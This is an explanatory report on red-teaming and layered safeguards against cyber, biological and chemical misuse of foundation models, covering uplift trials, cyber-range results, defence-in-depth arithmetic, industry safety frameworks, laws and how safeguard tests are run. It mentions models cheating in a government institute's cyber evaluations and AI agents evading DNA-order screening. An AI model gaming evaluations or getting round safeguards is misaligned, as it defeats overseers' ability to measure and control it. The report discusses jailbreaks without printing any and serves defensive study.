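# Red-teaming and layered safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical misuse of foundation models

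## What the safeguards are meant to prevent

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can be used for many purposes, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that can explain enzyme chemistry to a student or find a bug in a programmer's code can also help a poisoner or a thief. Specialists call such knowledge dual use because it can serve attack as well as science or defence.

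Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, as distinct from a model acting wrongly on its own. Developers worry most about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, often grouped as CBRN. Safeguards are measures that make a model harder to misuse. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, while others operate around it, such as software that screens prompts and answers, or staff who close abusive accounts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who has one doesn't need a new method for each request. Developers therefore use red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack the model to try to find such weaknesses before malicious users do.

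What a model adds to an attacker's existing capabilities is usually called uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes uplift as an increase in human capability that results from access to AI. Safety researchers ask whether that increase creates or amplifies a risk. The answer depends heavily on what people could do without the model. A model that repeats the contents of a library book gives little uplift to anyone who can borrow the book, however alarming the transcript looks. The better studies therefore compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

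Evaluators often measure dangerous capability with the safeguards switched off because this gives a fair estimate of what a successful jailbreak would release. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* reviews two years of work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and covers models released up to October 2025. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

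### Cyber, biology and chemistry

Cyber attack and defence draw on the same skills, since someone has to find a flaw in a program before anyone can repair or exploit it. Harm can follow at once, because an attacker needs little beyond a computer and an internet connection. Safeguards are hard to design because a request to look for weaknesses in a piece of software may read the same whether it comes from the company's own engineer or from an attacker. AISI suggests that categories of misuse with few benign applications may be easier to defend against without impairing legitimate use, but cyber has a great many benign applications.

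Biology differs because an attacker with a good answer from a model must still obtain materials and do laboratory work that often fails even for trained people. But the worst possible harm is greatest in biology, because a pathogen can copy itself and spread far from where someone released it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed over a hundred national security specialists, and 70% said that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that pandemic-capable biology was these experts' top concern, ahead of chemical attacks.

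Unlike a pathogen, a chemical agent does not reproduce, so the damage depends much more on how much of it the attacker can make and deliver. Chemical misuse also requires materials and practical skill. There is less public evidence about it than about cyber or biological misuse. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials of CBRN uplift from 2023 to 2026, and the laboratory trials in that comparison, including the largest, concern biology. AISI reports on "chemistry and biology" as a single domain. When a developer says it has tested its CBRN safeguards, it is therefore worth checking which of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks the tests covered.

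### Who the attackers are

In most public discussion, the attacker is a novice with bad intentions and no training. Novices are numerous, and the worry is that a model could give them the patient, expert teaching they lack. Skilled individuals, such as working biologists or professional security testers, need less teaching and can tell a good answer from a bad one. Criminal groups matter mainly in cyber, where there is money to make. They can pay for access, divide the labour and run the same attack against many victims. States have their own laboratories, staff and budgets, so they have less to learn from a model, though it may still save them time.

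AI also helps people above the bottom of this range. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) widen the set of people who can use specialised biological design software. It adds that agents also "raise the ceiling", because an expert can test and refine far more designs than before.

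The few real cases on record fit the second half of that argument fairly well. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed five instances in which it had disrupted use of its models that could have supported biological weapons development. Bettelheim and Owens report that two of them involved researchers who sought help with gain-of-function work, which enhances dangerous viruses in order to study them. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence of serious dual-use research linked to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls", not as a sign of an imminent attack, and it conceded that intent is hard to determine when sophisticated users can hide their motives. The users in these cases were not the untrained loners whom most uplift trials try to imitate, although five cases from one company may not be representative, and a developer will notice some kinds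 of user more easily than others.

### What models can do in cyber

AISI grades cyber tasks by the experience a human would need to complete them. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level tasks. By the time of AISI's trends report, the best models completed half of them. In 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, which typically requires more than ten years of experience. Models of that period still did poorly on a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker must carry out a long sequence of steps.

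Models overcame that last limitation in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, follows many good defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke through without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

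*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports AISI's own substantial reservations about how far the results would carry over to a real company. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders. It was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. An error in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the test also left out a larger budget and human guidance, either of which might have improved the models' results.

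These reservations apply more to the absolute level of skill than to the change in it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, also attempted Zero Energy and failed every time. A forgiving range cannot by itself explain why one generation always fails and the next always succeeds. The security firm Irregular found a smaller gap when it tested the models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on challenges rated hard rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, while neither model solved any in the top, "elite" class. Any single score also needs careful reading, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it has found that measured capability changes when testers raise the cap on computing power.

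Trials with human participants have produced much smaller effects. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI and set all of them attack exercises of varying difficulty. The uplift for completing a whole attack was generally not statistically significant. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained participants. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. Safeguards hindered participants but did not block them completely. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups.

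This trial does not necessarily contradict the Zero Energy result. It ended in January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It also measured how well a person attacks with an assistant's help, whereas Zero Energy measured a model working alone. If a model can run the attack itself, a novice no longer has to learn much beyond how to get the model to comply, and the safeguards become the main obstacle.

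### What models can do in biology and chemistry

The best models now outscore human experts on written biology tests. People with doctorates or equivalent experience score 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions, and the best models in its trends report scored up to 60% higher in relative terms. On questions about why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong, models beat the experts by almost 90%. Models also help non-experts. People who used a model to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people who had only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of 57 novices working at a computer, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without.

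Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that would normally screen for dangerous content. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

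AI gave no uplift on the most important measure, though the AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Low completion rates limited the statistical power of the separate comparisons, so Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling.

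Models that outscore virologists gave novices little help in the lab. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the participants' conversations with the models, attributes part of this result to the models' frequently wrong advice. It also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND published the reanalysis in November 2026, and it is the newest public work on the question. Another possible explanation is tacit knowledge, the feel for equipment and living cells that people acquire only by practice. If that is the barrier, it should hold for some time, because text cannot easily convey such knowledge. However, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory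 skills.

The reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring, because wrong advice is a defect that developers have commercial reasons to fix and are already fixing. But better advice does not guarantee that a novice can complete an experiment. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing a technique demonstrated still mattered a lot. Repeating the trial with current models would tell us more than further argument about the old one. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues tested for the same link in one of their tasks and found no significant association.

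Public data on models' chemistry abilities come mostly from written tests. Experts score 48% on AISI's chemistry questions, and when AISI reported, models' performance in chemistry was "quickly catching up" with their lead in biology. Little is known about how these results translate to laboratory work.

### Defence in depth

No safeguard catches everything, so developers use several together and require an attacker to get past all of them, an approach called defence in depth. Layers that are mediocre on their own can combine into a very good system. Suppose a model has three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first layer. If the second layer misses a tenth of those, 10 remain, and if the third misses a tenth of the remainder, one gets through. The combined miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

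The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack which has beaten one layer is no more likely than any other to beat the next. If the same technique defeats all three layers, the 100 attacks that pass the first also pass the others, and the system misses 10%, the same as a single layer. In general, the system's miss rate is the first layer's miss rate, times the share of those attacks that the second layer also misses, times the share of the remaining attacks that the third misses. If each of those two shares is a half, the result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, which is a quarter of the single-layer rate but 25 times the 0.1% expected from independent layers. If a developer reports only how each layer performs by itself, readers therefore can't work out the miss rate of the whole system.

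Attackers can also try repeatedly. Someone with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failure and a universal jailbreak, once found, keeps working until someone fixes it. A layer that detects repeated attempts and closes the account limits how many attempts an attacker can make, which a better filter cannot do.

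In biology and chemistry, some of the layers of defence lie outside the model, because an attacker who jailbreaks it still needs materials and laboratory work. These barriers come closer to the independence that the arithmetic requires than two pieces of screening software do. They are not fully independent, because the model can also help an attacker get past them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes tests in which AI agents outscored the median human expert at laboratory automation and at evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In cyber, the only outer layer is the victim's own security, which Zero Energy tested.

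## Commitments, standards and laws on red-teaming and safeguards

Red-teaming and layered safeguards became an industry norm through voluntary commitments, about two years before binding rules arrived. On 21 July 2023, seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made a set of commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists internal and external red-teaming first. The companies agreed to have independent experts check, among other things, whether each major new model could lower the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons or help someone find and exploit software flaws. They also promised to publish the results of adversarial testing and to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses.

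The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, which exempted GPT-4 and Claude 2. They set no standard for how much red-teaming is enough and described such testing as "an open area of scientific inquiry". The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

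Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that publishes shared safety guidance. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In October 2023 the Forum's *What is red teaming?* defined red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. This definition is very broad. In one of the Forum's examples, Anthropic had biosecurity experts spend more than 150 hours with a model whose monitoring was off, to learn what the model could do. In another, Microsoft had more than 50 specialists attack Bing Chat with its protections in place. Only Microsoft's exercise tested safeguards, so a company could keep a promise to red-team without learning whether its safeguards work.

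President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to share safety test results with the government. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) called the official notion of red-teaming "strikingly vague", partly because the order did not specify which kinds of bad behaviour testers should look for. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 companies, including the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by the UK and South Korea. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would deem a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy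 a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below them. These commitments extended the 2023 promise, which had been to test models.

Each company still sets its own thresholds for severe risk. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

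### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The developer first names a risk and works out a threat model, which describes who might attack, what steps they would take, and which step currently stops them. The developer then sets a threshold, the level of capability at which the model would help an attacker past that step. Testers measure the model against the threshold, usually with safeguards off. If the model crosses it, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead with training or release, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

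The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on cyber risks reproduces Microsoft's cyber thresholds. At the "medium" level, a model partly automates separate tasks, such as picking targets, for a low-skilled attacker. At "high", it gives a low- to medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks, for example by finding a series of previously unknown flaws. At "critical", it either gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in exploiting major flaws or lets a well-resourced expert carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets.

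A developer could base its threshold on training compute, risk or capability. Training compute is the easiest to measure, but a model trained with more of it is not always more dangerous. Risk, meaning the probability and severity of harm, is the main concern, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Most members of the Forum have chosen capability as a compromise. Meta instead bases its thresholds on outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network.

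In cyber, the Forum reports a consensus around two triggers: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack on its own. The consensus is loose because companies define their thresholds differently, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Amazon bases its threshold on a moderately skilled attacker, roughly someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of the field. Microsoft's "high" level starts with less skilled people. OpenAI's "high" level doesn't specify an attacker and depends on whether the model removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale.

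The wording leaves room for judgement even within one company. Several thresholds depend on whether uplift is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", words that the Forum admits nobody has defined. Developers must each decide how much uplift is too much, which makes their decisions hard to compare. Meta's threshold concerns a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", but the Forum concedes that there is little agreement on what counts as best practice. AISI's Zero Energy network, for example, had good defences but no security team, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a Meta model that broke into it would have crossed Meta's threshold.

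The Forum notes that frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. Anthropic linked its five biological cases to state actors, which suggests that this omission is serious.

### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

*Frontier Mitigations* sorts safeguards into five kinds, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) applies the same scheme to biology. The taxonomy also marks which measures appeared in every Forum member's safety framework in July 2025, which appeared in only some, and which were still experimental.

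| Kind of safeguard | Measures and their standing in July 2025 | Limits the Forum admits |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the model knows | Filtering of training data: some frameworks. Removal of knowledge after training: some, still experimental | The same knowledge serves vaccine research, and further training can restore it |
| Training the model's behaviour | Training to refuse harmful requests: all frameworks | It changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capability intact |
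| Detection and intervention | Automated screening of prompts and answers: all. Custom-trained classifiers and monitoring for abuse: some | Attackers can evade it, and it blocks legitimate scientific questions |
| Access control | Staged release and location blocks: some. Identity checks: experimental | Checks raise privacy concerns, and stolen identities can defeat them |
| Support for outside defenders | Screening of DNA orders by suppliers (not rated) | No legal mandate, so some suppliers do not screen |

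All members used refusal training and automated screening, but the other layers varied by company. The Forum recommends that developers combine several layers chosen to fit specific threats. It declines to name an ideal combination because nobody yet knows how well each measure stands up to new attacks. The taxonomy therefore catalogues safeguards, but readers cannot use it to judge whether a particular developer has done enough.

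The biology paper also says that layers should have "uncorrelated failure modes", an independence that calculations about defence in depth rely on. The Forum states this as a design goal but provides no way to measure whether a real system meets it. The closest it comes is its advice in *Frontier Mitigations* to test safeguards both individually and together, since parts that work well separately may fail in combination. The Forum also reports that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, and it advises developers to keep measuring after release because attackers improve.

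The biology paper also notes that an outright refusal alerts attackers that they have been detected, which may lead them to change approach and become harder to detect. In some cases, monitoring may therefore work better as a substitute for refusal rather than an additional layer. The Forum also warns that one company's safeguards may become obsolete once another developer trains an equally capable model without any. It concludes that measures outside the model, such as checks on DNA orders, matter more as capabilities spread.

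The February 2026 cyber report is more pessimistic about technical safeguards than the biology paper. Methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a model remain largely experimental in cyber, and the Forum says that detecting malicious intent is "very difficult" and often requires information beyond the request. The report also places the final decision about acceptable risk outside the companies. It says developers can be open about their thresholds, but weighing risks against benefits needs input from policymakers and others.

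The Forum's executive director told a US House subcommittee that the organisation is supported by industry and works closely with its six member firms (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). His testimony also lists red-teaming and defence in depth among the foundations of security for advanced AI. The Forum's admissions are credible because they hardly flatter its members. Its statements about consensus deserve more caution, since they describe what members have written down and do not report whether any member has fallen short.

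### What binds and what does not

Governments have adopted parts of this practice to very different degrees. The table compares five American and European instruments.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Red-teaming and safeguards | Who checks | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 (drafts of 2024 and 2025) | Developers of dual-use foundation models | Recommends both | Nobody | Voluntary guidance |
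| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Signatories; its safety chapter concerns the most capable models | Requires both | The EU's AI Office | Voluntary to sign, but a route to compliance with a binding law |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of very large models; the main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Requires a published framework and compliance with it; prescribes no particular tests or safeguards | California's attorney general | Binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
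| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models who choose to take part | Government vetting before release; no duty to red-team or add safeguards | Federal agencies | Voluntary |
| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Internal controls and external audits; the announced deadlines do not mention red-teaming | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its board | Voluntary |

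*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), from the US standards agency NIST, gives guidance on the whole process, from anticipating misuse to responding after release. Of the five instruments, it addresses misuse most directly. It has no legal force and matters mainly as a reference for companies and other rule-makers.

The EU has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. The law presumes such risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signatories must assess chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, among others, and their safeguards must withstand attempts to bypass them, such as jailbreaking.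 They are also generally expected to involve independent outside evaluators. Signatories send their safety frameworks to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including help with CBRN weapons. They must follow that framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law lets developers set their own thresholds but makes them liable to legal penalties if they violate their frameworks. Under the voluntary Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its own framework risked little beyond damage to its reputation.

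Participation has remained voluntary at the federal level. The executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026), sets up a process for the government to vet advanced models for national security risks before public release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators 30 days of early access, down from 90 days in earlier drafts.

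Outsiders have had trouble judging what this vetting involves. On 9 September, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups objected to the confidential process and asked the president to publish the framework behind the vetting and develop it openly. There is a case for keeping some details secret, because a full account of the tests could help attackers and let developers prepare for the tests, but this does not justify withholding basic facts such as which risks the government examines and what happens after a bad result.

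The White House Accord followed on 29 September, when the president and leaders of the six companies signed a text with four voluntary steps. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

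The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

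The audits may also have little to do with misuse. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes a model acting wrongly on its own, so a company could satisfy the wording with controls on its own AI agents and leave its jailbreak defences unexamined. The auditors could examine both, but the published deadlines do not require them to.

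China has similar frameworks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that uses "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. It covers seven areas of risk, including cyber offence and biological and chemical misuse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to 13 models from ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and ByteDance. For cyber risks, the paper distinguished models that help a human attacker from models that attack alone, much as the Frontier Model Forum does.

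One institute tested many developers' models against a common scheme, which makes the results easier to compare than under the usual American arrangement, where each company assesses its own models. However, the institute has no power to delay a release. The February 2026 update covered cyber but did not revisit biology and chemistry. Its cyber findings were out of date within months, because newer models could complete tasks requiring long sequences of planning that the tested models had failed.

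### Whether companies can move the bar

The most obvious objection to this system is that companies can rewrite the thresholds they set. The pressure to do so may be greatest when a profitable model is ready but its safeguards are not. A company can raise its threshold for "intolerable" risk without technically breaking the Seoul commitments.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

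In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped this unilateral promise in the policy's third version, released in February 2026. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could take the lead. It replaced the promise with more regular public reporting on risks.

Defenders of flexible rules reply that the science is too young for fixed ones, and there is good evidence for this. The Forum's cyber report notes that a capability that looks advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. Meserole told Congress that many public cyber benchmarks are close to saturation, the point at which models score too highly to be told apart. A law written in 2023 around that year's tests would have been outdated by 2026. Developers have also learned which safeguards work by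 trying them, and a rule that locked in the early ones could have delayed better ones.

Some revisions, though, respond to competition rather than to scientific findings. A company that replaces a saturated benchmark with a harder one is applying what it has learned about measurement. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's revision are both closer to lowering requirements because a competitor has none.

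There is still a serious argument for the competitor clause, based on uplift. If an attacker can already get the same help from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent little additional harm and still inconvenience honest users. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all the others, and each of them can truthfully say that its own model adds little to the danger.

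Rules can leave methods flexible while making it harder for developers to weaken their standards without disclosure. California's SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework, but the developer must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The EU's AI Office receives the frameworks of the Code's signatories and can challenge one that falls short of the AI Act. Outside groups have also begun to propose common standards, such as the Minimal Standard for Safeguards from the research organisation FAR.AI. A weakness of SB 53 is that a developer can lawfully publish an undemanding framework and comply with it. The EU's approach avoids this only if the AI Office has the staff and expertise to disagree with a company about its own model.

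## How red-teaming is carried out

An auditor checking a developer's claims about misuse needs results from two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards off. Safeguard red-teaming measures how hard it is to get the model to help with misuse when its safeguards are on. People call both "red-teaming". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), for instance, lists expert red-teaming, automated tests and human uplift trials as ways to measure dangerous capabilities.

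Anthropic's models of June 2026 show why a developer needs to test both with and without safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and found it far better than the older Claude Opus 4.8 at developing software exploits. Fable 5, a model of the same class for general release, has classifiers (smaller systems that screen requests) that detect cyber work and pass it to Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The Mythos 5 result indicates how much capability a successful jailbreak could release. Safeguard red-teaming estimates how much work it takes to reach that capability from what an ordinary Fable 5 user gets.

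Safeguard tests are also hard to interpret without a capability test. When a protected model gives a useless answer, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may have lacked the capability to give a useful one. A developer who can't tell which may rely on safeguards that then fail on a more capable model.

### The steps of an exercise

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. Developers should then list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the red-teaming for an imaginary developer, providing a useful ideal to compare real exercises against.

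Red-teamers first choose which attacker to imitate. Clymer and colleagues imitate a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The rest of the exercise depends on this choice, because safeguards that exhaust a novice may barely slow a state laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, considers a novice pursuing a known pathogen at one capability level and an expert pursuing a new one at the next. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) say that academic work often neglects this step. They want researchers to test against clear product rules and what real attackers might do before testing against abstract ethical principles.

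Next, specialists in the threat write a set of forbidden requests that represents the steps toward harm. This is hard when there are many routes to harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest picking tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work, because someone who can't get the model's help with even those probably can't get its help with the rest.

The developer must also define success in advance, and definitions vary. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains. Clymer and colleagues require a jailbreak's answers to match those from unrestricted access. OpenAI first checks how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, then how much it degrades the model's competence. A jailbreak could pass one of these tests and fail another. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic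 Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a public dispute of this kind shortly after Fable 5 launched.

Testers should have at least the access, information and money that the imagined attacker would have. In Clymer and colleagues' design, testers may use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, and may spend months searching after release. Contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, while members of the public earn money only when they succeed. Contractors should not own shares in the developer, because shareholders gain from a smooth launch. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, to keep the others from getting bored and reducing their effort.

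Testers who keep losing accounts to bans spend less time looking for flaws. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have been banned, and add a time penalty to the testers' scores. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

Testers may rephrase requests, split them up, tackle them in any order and submit any part of the model's output. A grader scores each submission from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. The score therefore doesn't depend on the model's capability, since a mediocre answer from the protected model still scores 1 if the unprotected model's answer is equally mediocre. Testers don't see the correct answers beforehand, but they can resubmit without penalty, at most once every five minutes. A real attacker would get no such feedback and could lose weeks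 to a wrong answer, so the exercise tends to overstate the risk.

The result for each tester is a curve that plots requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards. Clymer and colleagues convert these curves into an estimate of risk with the equation

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Here r is the number of requests an attacker needs, Q is the number they would make per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the number of days the safeguards add. The functions p_pre and p_post give the chance of success after a given time, without and with safeguards respectively. Suppose an attacker needs 100 requests and makes five a day with an unprotected model. They would finish in 20 days, or in 60 if evading the safeguards took another 40. If 30% of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60, the safeguards would reduce the number who complete their requests by five-sixths,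 even though all of them could in principle have succeeded.

Expected harm is then the number of attempts per year, times the damage from a success, times the chance of success averaged over how long attackers persist. The developer subtracts the expected harm in a world without the model. Experts must estimate most of these inputs. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and concede that some of its assumptions are false. It assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful because a universal jailbreak posted online helps every attacker at once.

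Finally, the developer repairs the weaknesses and tests again. The new results can be misleading if the safeguards have learned to recognise the testers' particular attacks while the underlying weakness remains. For this reason, the developer described by Clymer and colleagues trains on the testers' attacks only through the routine patching that will also run after release. OpenAI reserves some of its automated attackers for testing only.

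Testing continues after release because far more people can then look for flaws. Clymer and colleagues allow one month to correct a dangerous weakness. In their example simulation, risk takes three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appears, so one month is fast enough. They admit that a month would be too slow for an attack that takes only days, which is a serious limitation for cyber misuse.

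### Who does the testing

Large developers usually combine several kinds of tester.

| Tester | Good at finding | Tends to miss | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Flaws that show up only with inside access | Blind spots that colleagues share | Selected results in a system card |
| Domain experts | Harmless-looking answers that would really help an attacker | Jailbreaks, unless they also have security skills | Scores and refusal rates, often through the developer |
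| Contractors | Jailbreaks that take practice against one company's safeguards | Attacks outside the agreed scope and hours | Often an overall verdict without the firm's name |
| Paid public contests | Many varied jailbreaks | Subtle flaws that require inside knowledge | Totals, and sometimes a research paper |
| Automated attackers | Huge numbers of variations on known attacks | Approaches far from their starting material | Success rates or computing time |
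| Government institutes | Complex flaws, with deep access and security expertise | Whatever the company does not open to them | Mostly the company's account |

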